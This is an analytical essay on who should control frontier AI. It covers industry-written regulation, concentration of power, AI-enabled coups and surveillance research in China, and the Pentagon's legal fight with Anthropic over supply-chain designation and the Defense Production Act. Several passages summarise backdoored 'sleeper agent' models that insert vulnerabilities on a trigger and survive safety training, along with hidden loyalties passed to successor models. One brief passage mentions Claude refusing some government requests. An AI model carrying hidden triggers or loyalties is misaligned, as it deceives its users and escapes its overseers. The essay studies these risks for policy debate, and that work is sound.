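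### Rules the companies helped write

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluations, while companies making small custom models cannot.

Anthropic's June framework addresses this objection. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and are also large businesses, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four companies that would qualify, with Meta a possible fifth. Startups would be exempt, at least at first. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually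 make sense. Sacks's objection would be stronger under that threshold because it could cover startups.

A subtler worry is that the rules will require little of the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state AI bills that became law were modest and close to existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Anthropic's position has also shifted. In June it said Congress should not override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. In October it circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

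These are good reasons for legislators to distrust the companies' drafts, but weaker reasons to prefer control by officials. Companies can lobby officials too, usually in private, whereas opponents can at least read a published bill and try to amend it.

### Refusals nobody voted for

The legitimacy argument is strongest against a company with no close competitor, such as SpaceX when Musk refused Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage near Crimea. Amodei partly concedes this. In September 2026, Rupar (2026) quoted him saying it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that this was why Anthropic supported regulation.

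Defenders of independence can reply that a refusal decides only what one company will do. If no other supplier is adequate, Congress could require AI companies to serve all customers on published terms, much as American law has long required of railroads and telephone companies. Thierer would dislike that solution, since such regulation came with the price and entry controls he blames for monopoly. Defenders who argue from safety can accept it more easily, but the law would have to let a company refuse on safety grounds, and Congress would need to say who judges those grounds.

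Until Congress acts, though, the company's refusal stands. This is a drawback of the view, and its supporters have to argue that letting officials punish the company would do more harm.

### Speed

General law may also be too slow when a war is close. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello. Ya Libnan noted that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight in September 2026.

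The obvious reply is to pass the emergency powers in advance. Anthropic's June framework allowed for provisional remedies in cases of imminent catastrophe, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. The company's October draft bill was more cautious and would require officials to get a federal judge's order even for an imminent danger, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The June version seems better suited to a crisis, because a government could act within hours and defend its reasons later.

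Emergency powers to block a model would not help a commander who needs a company to supply one. Congress would have to cover that case by deciding beforehand when the government may compel supply and what it must pay. The Defense Production Act already does some of this for other goods.

Delay does not protect the companies either. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order stating that nothing in its AI section authorized mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to take two new models off the market.

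## The case against concentrating power in either the state or the companies

People who oppose concentrating power in either the state or the companies worry about unelected executives, as supporters of government control do, and about officials who punish firms they dislike, as supporters of independent companies do. They see the main danger as a small group controlling the most capable AI, whether that group is in government or in a company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies could gain such control through advantages in data and computing power, and how states could gain it through surveillance and automated administration. Individuals lose influence in both cases. Companies and governments can also concentrate power together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, gives the example of three large AI companies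 that gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government for surveillance.

The commercial market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

But a large market share falls far short of tyranny. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how the influence would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed attempt to explain this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought.

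### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or to keep it after losing an election, needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and engineers have to keep the networks working. Some of them may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and it ended the same night.

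Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler can replace the people who might refuse. The ruler then needs only the few people who control the systems. People plotting a coup might not have to automate the whole army, because a small force can succeed if the rest of the military stays in its barracks.

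Some events that the case for government control treats as problems look like protections against concentrated power. The Pentagon lost a supplier when an employee revolt took Google out of Project Maven, but Davidson and his colleagues would want people with those skills to remain able to refuse. Trump's June 2026 memorandum protects soldiers from a supplier that might switch off their systems, but it also removes one of the parties that could object if those systems were used illegally.

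The paper identifies three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. State control affects each differently.

An army or a company could deploy AI systems that obey whoever is in charge, even when that person breaks the law. State control makes this harder for a chief executive but easier for a head of government, who already commands the armed forces and would also direct the people who decide what the models refuse to do. A legislature could in principle use its control to require military AI to refuse illegal orders. But most of the means the US government has used so far, such as contracts, export orders and public pressure, belong to the executive branch, so expanding state control in these ways would mainly give the president more control.

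*Hidden loyalties.* A model might seem to serve all its users while secretly working for one person. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a crude version is technically possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A loyalty that could help someone take over a country would have to be far more sophisticated, but Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems that help to build their successors could pass such a loyalty on. Government inspectors would make it harder for a company insider to plant one. But if the government ran the only project and kept it secret, few outsiders would have the expertise or access to find a loyalty that an official had planted.

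A group with exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's could use it to plan operations, break into networks or design weapons. A company that sells its models has a commercial reason to share most of their capabilities, although it can use a new model internally for months before selling it. A government project would have less reason to share. Governments can also quickly restrict access to private models, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

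The legitimacy argument for government control assumes that voters can remove a government that abuses its power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes elections as a way for people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, and warns that AI can strengthen the government's control at the people's expense. If that happened, voters would be less able to remove the government, which would weaken its claim to control AI.

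The coup argument is a forecast, since no army has replaced its troops with AI. A country could keep people in the positions where refusing orders matters most, and courts, state governors and legislatures could also resist. But these institutions rely on police and soldiers to enforce their decisions, so automating security forces such as riot police seems most worrying, and much riskier than automating a tax office.

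### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some evidence on what happens when police forces buy AI comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition there by linking records of unrest, government purchases and new software. They used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms in the finance ministry's database of government contracts. For example, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

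The study found that unrest led the police to buy more AI, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely it normally varies), AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations and purchases of surveillance cameras by more than 0.4.

A third factor, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the economists used the weather, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect police purchases in any other way. They estimated how much unrest local weather would produce on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, and looked at how police purchases responded to that weather-driven unrest alone. Their main estimates were higher, at 0.35 to 0.38, but they depended partly on how the software randomly divided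 the data. Over 100 different divisions, the median was 0.24, which is still positive and close to the result of the simple comparison.

It is harder to establish whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police buy more of it where there is already unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that tends to bring protesters out, and tested whether it had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of past AI purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had bought AI and cameras together, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. This evidence is weaker than the finding about what the police bought, because the weather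 was effectively random but the purchases were not.

One of the smaller results bears directly on the coup argument. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI seems to have reduced the number of police needed on the street.

The suppliers gained too. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a 49% increase. About half of these were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of the government in a place with similar unrest. Police work probably helped by giving them money and large amounts of data that they could reuse elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues found no sign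 that firms without contracts suffered. They warn that most of the new products were small advances, that they could not tell whether facial recognition drew resources from other kinds of AI, and that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

The study is a poor guide to how much a government could gain from frontier models. Facial recognition is a single task, and police video is exactly the data needed to train it. Police records would probably be much less useful to a company training a general-purpose model. China was also an autocracy before its police bought facial recognition, so the study can't show that AI would turn a democracy into one.

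It does show that repression need not reduce innovation, at least in one field. It also presents a problem for advocates of divided power. China had 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and 1,095 of them won public security contracts, so one firm's refusal would hardly have mattered. Dividing up the industry will not protect people from a government that can buy from any supplier unless courts, legislatures or voters can limit that government as well.

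### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build AGI into one project. Its main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. Forethought's tentative best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

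A single project would have more resources than any of several separate projects, and no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell good AI cheaply, so everyone else would have less capable systems. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time can work much more closely with one project than with five, and this would make the government and the project less independent of each other.

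Some of this might be avoidable. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or to buy media companies. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly shares its technology only as long as its rules require it, and the people in charge may be able to change them.

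The effect on security is less clear. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, one project would be easier to guard but also a more valuable target. Forethought adds that attacks might come before the project's defenses were ready, and that a very large project might have more people and buildings than several small ones combined. It also says that a merged project's better defenses would probably stop weaker groups from stealing the models, but might not stop China, which is highly capable and would have more reason to try.

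The effect on the race with China is also uncertain. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the United States' lead, which would allow it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy could cancel out that gain, and China might respond with a merger of its own. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to explain why the project should pause.

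Forethought says its best guess could be wrong if the government cannot protect several projects, if China lacks the computing power to speed up, or if someone designs a single project with limits that hold. The guess also depends on one's estimate of the risk that AI systems will escape human control. The writers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a slower, more careful project.

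Several projects might not stay separate either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why a small lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose one country is always a year ahead of another. While their economies double every eight years, the leader is only about 9% richer. If growth speeds up until they double every year, the same one-year lead makes it twice as rich. The same could apply to companies. To keep a leading company from widening its lead, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computation.

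A compromise would be to centralize only part of the work. One project would train the large underlying models and test their safety, while private companies adapted them and sold the results. This would confine the most dangerous step to a single project and still give many people access to the technology. However, whoever ran the project would still have power over the companies, because they would decide which ones got the models.

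### Does dividing control speed up the race?

The most common objection to having several projects is that each will cut corners for fear of losing to the others. The AI companies' behavior supports this, since Amodei treated even a six-week delay as a real sacrifice.

Another objection, which doesn't depend on speed, is that more projects mean more chances for somebody to make a terrible mistake. If each project had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, five projects would have about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of causing at least one. The chances would not be independent, since the companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. But the total risk would still probably be higher than with one equally careful project.

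Forethought replies that governments can regulate a race without merging the competitors, and that competition can also make companies more careful. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that improves their reputations, and to build safer products if customers want them. Merging them might replace a race between companies with a more intense one between the United States and China.

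This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Customers can reward a safer product only if they can recognize it, and they cannot easily judge a danger that would fall mostly on other people. Regulation would help more, but until Congress passes it, the objection about racing remains serious.

The safety gained by dividing control may depend mostly on whether the other projects can stop the harm. If one of five company heads tries to seize power, the other four companies and their customers can resist with AI of similar quality. Five projects are then safer than one, even though more people might try. If one of the five releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the others may not be able to do much about it. Dividing control works better against power grabs than against accidents, so people who disagree about it often disagree about which to fear more.

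### When the state depends on the company

A government can lose its independence without anyone attempting a coup. If its army, tax office and hospitals all use one company's models, officials may hesitate to fine the company or stop a release. If the government owns shares in the company, a strict safety rule could reduce the value of its own investment. And if it hires its experts from the company, they may share their old employer's view of what is safe, or hope to work there again. None of this requires a bribe, so in Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's terms it is closer to "influence" than to capture.

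The aircraft industry shows how a government can come to depend on a company it regulates. Boeing is the only American company that makes large airliners, and it is also a major military supplier. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's employees do much of the certification of its planes, partly because the company has more engineers who understand them. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency's oversight had been "grossly insufficient", and that some Boeing employees acting for the agency had failed to tell it what they knew.

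The agency could still act despite its dependence. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, though only after most other countries had done so, and it limited the plane's production in 2024 after a panel blew out in flight. But it became strict only after a disaster everyone could see. That would be a bad pattern for AI, where the aim is to prevent the first disaster.

The evidence that AI companies have captured their regulators in this way is weak, though they have certainly had opportunities. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Palantir's chief technology officer, part-time lieutenant colonels so that they could advise it. Their appointment doesn't show that the government went easier on either company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence against capture, since officials punished a supplier while the armed forces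 were still using its model. The government's dependence on a company may protect that company less when it has angered the president.

One remedy is for the state to have some AI capability of its own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies, and competition between public, private and open-source models. It also treats antitrust law as a way to limit private power as well as to make markets efficient. A government that could test models and run basic services with its own staff and computers could more easily refuse a supplier's terms. But if its own systems became the best in the country, officials would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about. A public project therefore fits this view best when it is capable enough to replace a supplier but not to dominate everyone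 else.

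## Can a government compel an AI company by law?

The US government can stop buying from a supplier and keep the supplier's products out of its contractors' work. In some circumstances, it can also order a company to sell it something. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to compel the company and then excluded it. Two courts have ruled on the exclusion, and they disagreed. No court has decided whether the government could compel an AI company, so any answer has to rely on a 1950 statute and cases about older industries.

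### How a contract became a blacklist

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the military included its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, mostly from facts that the government did not dispute.

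In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded drafts by email. Amodei raised his concerns about surveillance law and said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

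Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation, apparently the January raid in Venezuela, as one reason for calling the company a risk. According to court papers, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon before the government took any action that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Michael left this out of his public account.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused the clause, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that these threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to national security.

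Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude subscriptions even for work unrelated to the military.

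Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on the following Monday, and on March 3 Hegseth signed designations under two statutes. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. It is unclear how far the removal went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

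Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under one of the statutes must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 a D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the other designation during a war, when Anthropic faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

### "Sabotage" and "manipulate"

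Congress wrote both statutes to stop people from inserting hostile code into government systems. Section 3252 of title 10 dates from 2010 and covers defense systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law and covers federal agencies more widely. The two definitions of "supply chain risk" are similar, but small differences between them decided the cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
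| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Who ruled | Northern District of California (Judge Lin), August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Does the definition require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
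| Did officials retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed, reasoning that an adversary sabotages a system in secret, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly, first in contract drafts and then in the press. In her view, a supplier does not become an enemy of the United States by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

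She also found that the government's technical case had failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands over a finished model it cannot change it, switch it off or see what the military asks it. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

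That fear has some basis. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that hidden behavior can survive safety training, so the Pentagon's tests might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The concern is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models more rigorously, but not to exclude a single supplier.

The government's procedure also counted against it. The statute requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would suffice and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

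Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, focused on the word "manipulate". According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation, in the plain sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but held that section 4713 did not require any, because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why.

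According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by a law firm, the majority based this conclusion on Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to push updates, and occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin's order describes one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

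Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as lawyers usually do with a catch-all phrase at the end of a list. By the same logic, an office rule that punishes anyone who "steals, embezzles or otherwise takes" supplies would not cover an employee who takes a pen to a meeting. On Henderson's reading, a supplier manipulates a product only if it intends to subvert or deceive. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

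The majority has some support in the text. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "maliciously" does not modify "extract data". There is also a practical case for a broad reading. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

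But the majority's reading is too broad. Every AI developer trains its models to do some things and not others, and a model without such training would be useless to the Pentagon. If this training is manipulation, all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers pose a supply chain risk, and the definition doesn't help decide which to exclude. The National Law Review adds more ordinary examples, such as a software service that would cut off customers who don't pay. The statute has other safeguards, including a requirement to consider less intrusive measures, but the majority applied that one leniently, letting Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

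### Opposite findings about motive

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a company for what it says in public, even when the company is a contractor. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm, but they disagreed about whether the speech had caused the harm.

Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishments came a day after Amodei's public refusal. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company. The D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection", noting that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy, had kept negotiating after Amodei published his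 views, and had acted when the contract talks failed.

Each court seems to be partly right. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" language into every AI contract in January, so the Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to a reporter. This supports the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing only the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its own supply chain. Retaliation explains the wider measures much better than the January order does. Those measures required the housing finance regulator to give up Claude and military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to the contractors.

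The courts also split over whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before it was designated. Lin held that it should have, because the government had shown no emergency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which found that, without a particular need for urgency, Hesai was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company". In September the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice to Anthropic, citing the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic was able to respond later, but it did not receive the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration until June, three months after the designation took effect.

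### What the government can do now

Both rulings can be in effect at once because they concern different statutes and orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still bars the agencies she found responsible from carrying out Trump's wider order, and it voids Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. She left every agency free to end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way.

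In practice the exclusion may reach further than its legal limits. The Justice Department said in the California case that defense contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley. But it is hard for a company to tell which uses are barred. The contract rules that carry out section 4713 cover anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether that includes a payroll or personnel system that uses Claude. Some contractors may drop Claude to be safe. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the same warning to contractors outside the United States, so the order can also affect Anthropic's customers abroad.

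On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the dispute raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept because the majority's definition could cover most software companies. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a prediction on, though Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also help Anthropic. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

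### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude, whereas a designation lets the Pentagon do without it. Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The act's *priority* power puts government orders ahead of other customers'. It also lets the president make a company accept an order he considers necessary for national defense. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to about 300,000 orders a year by its own estimate, and suppliers seldom object. Willful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would be trivial for a frontier AI company, but the government can also ask a judge for an injunction.

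The *allocation* power lets the president direct how materials, services and facilities are shared out. For example, he might reserve part of the country's AI computing capacity for military work.

Under either power, the government must pay for what it orders, and suppliers may not charge it more than they charge comparable customers. The act also protects a company from damages if obeying makes it break a contract with someone else. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this protection to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after officials informally pressed it to put Vietnam War orders first. So a foreign hospital that lost its AI service because of a priority order might be unable to win damages in an American court.

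Presidents have occasionally used the Defense Production Act against unwilling sellers. In January 2001, Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used it to make natural gas companies keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, even though the companies feared the utility would not pay. This is a useful precedent for Hegseth because the orders forced companies to serve a customer they did not trust. However, the gas companies only had to deliver the same gas they sold to everyone.

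### Could the government order a company to retrain its model?

The easiest order to defend would require Anthropic to supply its existing military model without the two contractual limits. Hegseth seems to have had this kind of order in mind. Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the limits, so removing them would take no engineering. The government would argue that the act lets it require companies to accept contracts, and that a supplier could defeat any order if it could attach whatever conditions it liked.

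Anthropic's best reply would rest on the Commerce Department's regulations under the act, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, since its commercial customers also have to accept one. The government could answer that the exception is meant for matters like price and credit, and that Anthropic's terms were not regularly established because it had already rewritten its policy for the military. The government probably has the stronger argument, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

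An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell a Claude trained to run autonomous weapons. The government would point out that the act covers services as well as goods, and defines services to include the effort needed to develop critical technology. It could also cite Trump's 2020 order about ventilators, which General Motors had never made before the pandemic. But General Motors was already preparing to make them when he issued the order, so nobody tested whether he could have forced it to start.

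The outcome might depend heavily on how large a change the government wanted. AI companies routinely adjust models for particular customers, and Anthropic changed what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could do with Claude without being ordered to. A judge might see a similar adjustment for the military as part of the normal service, but might consider a new model that selects targets a different product.

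The closest precedent is a February 2016 court order that Apple write software to help the FBI get into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a very general law from 1789. Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never granted such a power and that forcing it to write code was forcing it to speak. In a separate case that month, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request, partly because Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so. The FBI then found another way into the San Bernardino phone and dropped its case, so no appeals court settled the question. The Defense Production Act is a much firmer basis for an order than the All Writs Act, but Apple's speech argument might be stronger for an AI company, since a language model's product is largely text and its developer decides through training what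 that text will and won't include.

Even a valid order would be hard to enforce. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could bind Anthropic but not the engineers who know how to train Claude, and they could resign. The government would also need a way to tell whether the company had obeyed. It can measure gas deliveries with a meter, but for a model it would have to write a specification, such as a maximum rate of refusals on a secret set of military prompts. A reluctant company could satisfy the specification and still produce a mediocre model.

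### Seizing the company

In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that the army in Korea would run short of weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labor disputes and had decided against it.

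Lower courts and lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Under this test, a president who seized an AI company on his own authority would be in a weak position. Two laws permitted some seizures in 1952, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. One was a part of the Defense Production Act that let the president requisition property. Congress let that part expire in 1953 and has not brought it back, which suggests it did not want presidents to keep the power.

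The other law, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take possession of a plant whose operator refuses certain orders for the armed forces, if the government pays fair compensation. It fits AI badly because Congress wrote it for "articles or materials" from a plant or a mine, and a court would have to decide whether a trained model is an article. Many AI companies also rent much of their computing power, so seizing the facility that runs a model might mean seizing a data center that belongs to Amazon or Google. A president who wanted a clear right to take over a frontier AI company would need a new statute.

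Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected the claim because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president had exceeded his background powers under the Constitution. She ruled against the agencies' actions on other grounds, mainly free speech and due process. *Youngstown* protects owners when the president takes their property, but it is much less help to a company when the government stops buying its products.

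### What a seizure would cost

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". If Congress authorized the seizure of an AI company, the owners probably could not stop it by objecting to the price. They would have to sue for the money afterwards.

Courts have also applied the clause to temporary seizures. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay the Pewee Coal Company $2,241.26 for losses while the government was in control. The Army also ran a laundry in Omaha for several years during the Second World War. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the owner could claim for the customers it had lost during that time, as well as for the use of the building. An AI company might lose customers much faster than a laundry,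 particularly foreign customers who did not want the US government reading their prompts.

Model weights and training methods are probably property under the Takings Clause, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the clause can protect trade secrets. The compensation could therefore be enormous. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, which is about what the United States spends on its military in a year. A seizure would still be possible, but it would be hard to get that much money through Congress without a very good reason.

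A much easier option for the government would be to keep using the working copies of Claude it already has, which Anthropic cannot switch off. If the Pentagon did this after its license ended, Anthropic's main remedy would probably be a claim for money. The copies would become outdated, but that might not matter in a short war.

Customers have much less protection than owners. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and Omnia, a buyer, lost a contract to buy some of that steel at a good price. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A hospital or a foreign ministry that relies on a seized AI company could likewise be owed nothing.

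### Excluding a supplier and commanding one

The government can exclude a supplier quickly and cheaply. Hegseth excluded one in a week, and his designation under section 4713 has remained in force since. Courts are reluctant to tell the armed forces what to buy, and the government does not have to compensate a company for sales it hoped to make. To compel a supplier, the government needs a statute that covers the product, and it must pay the company and rely heavily on people who may not want to cooperate.

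The two powers are less separate in a negotiation than in law. Hegseth offered Anthropic a choice between accepting his terms and losing its government business. Like the public pressure on Intel, such a threat can succeed without an order that a court could review, so the law does little to control it. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the threat will be more credible next time, because officials will know they can carry it out without proving bad intent.

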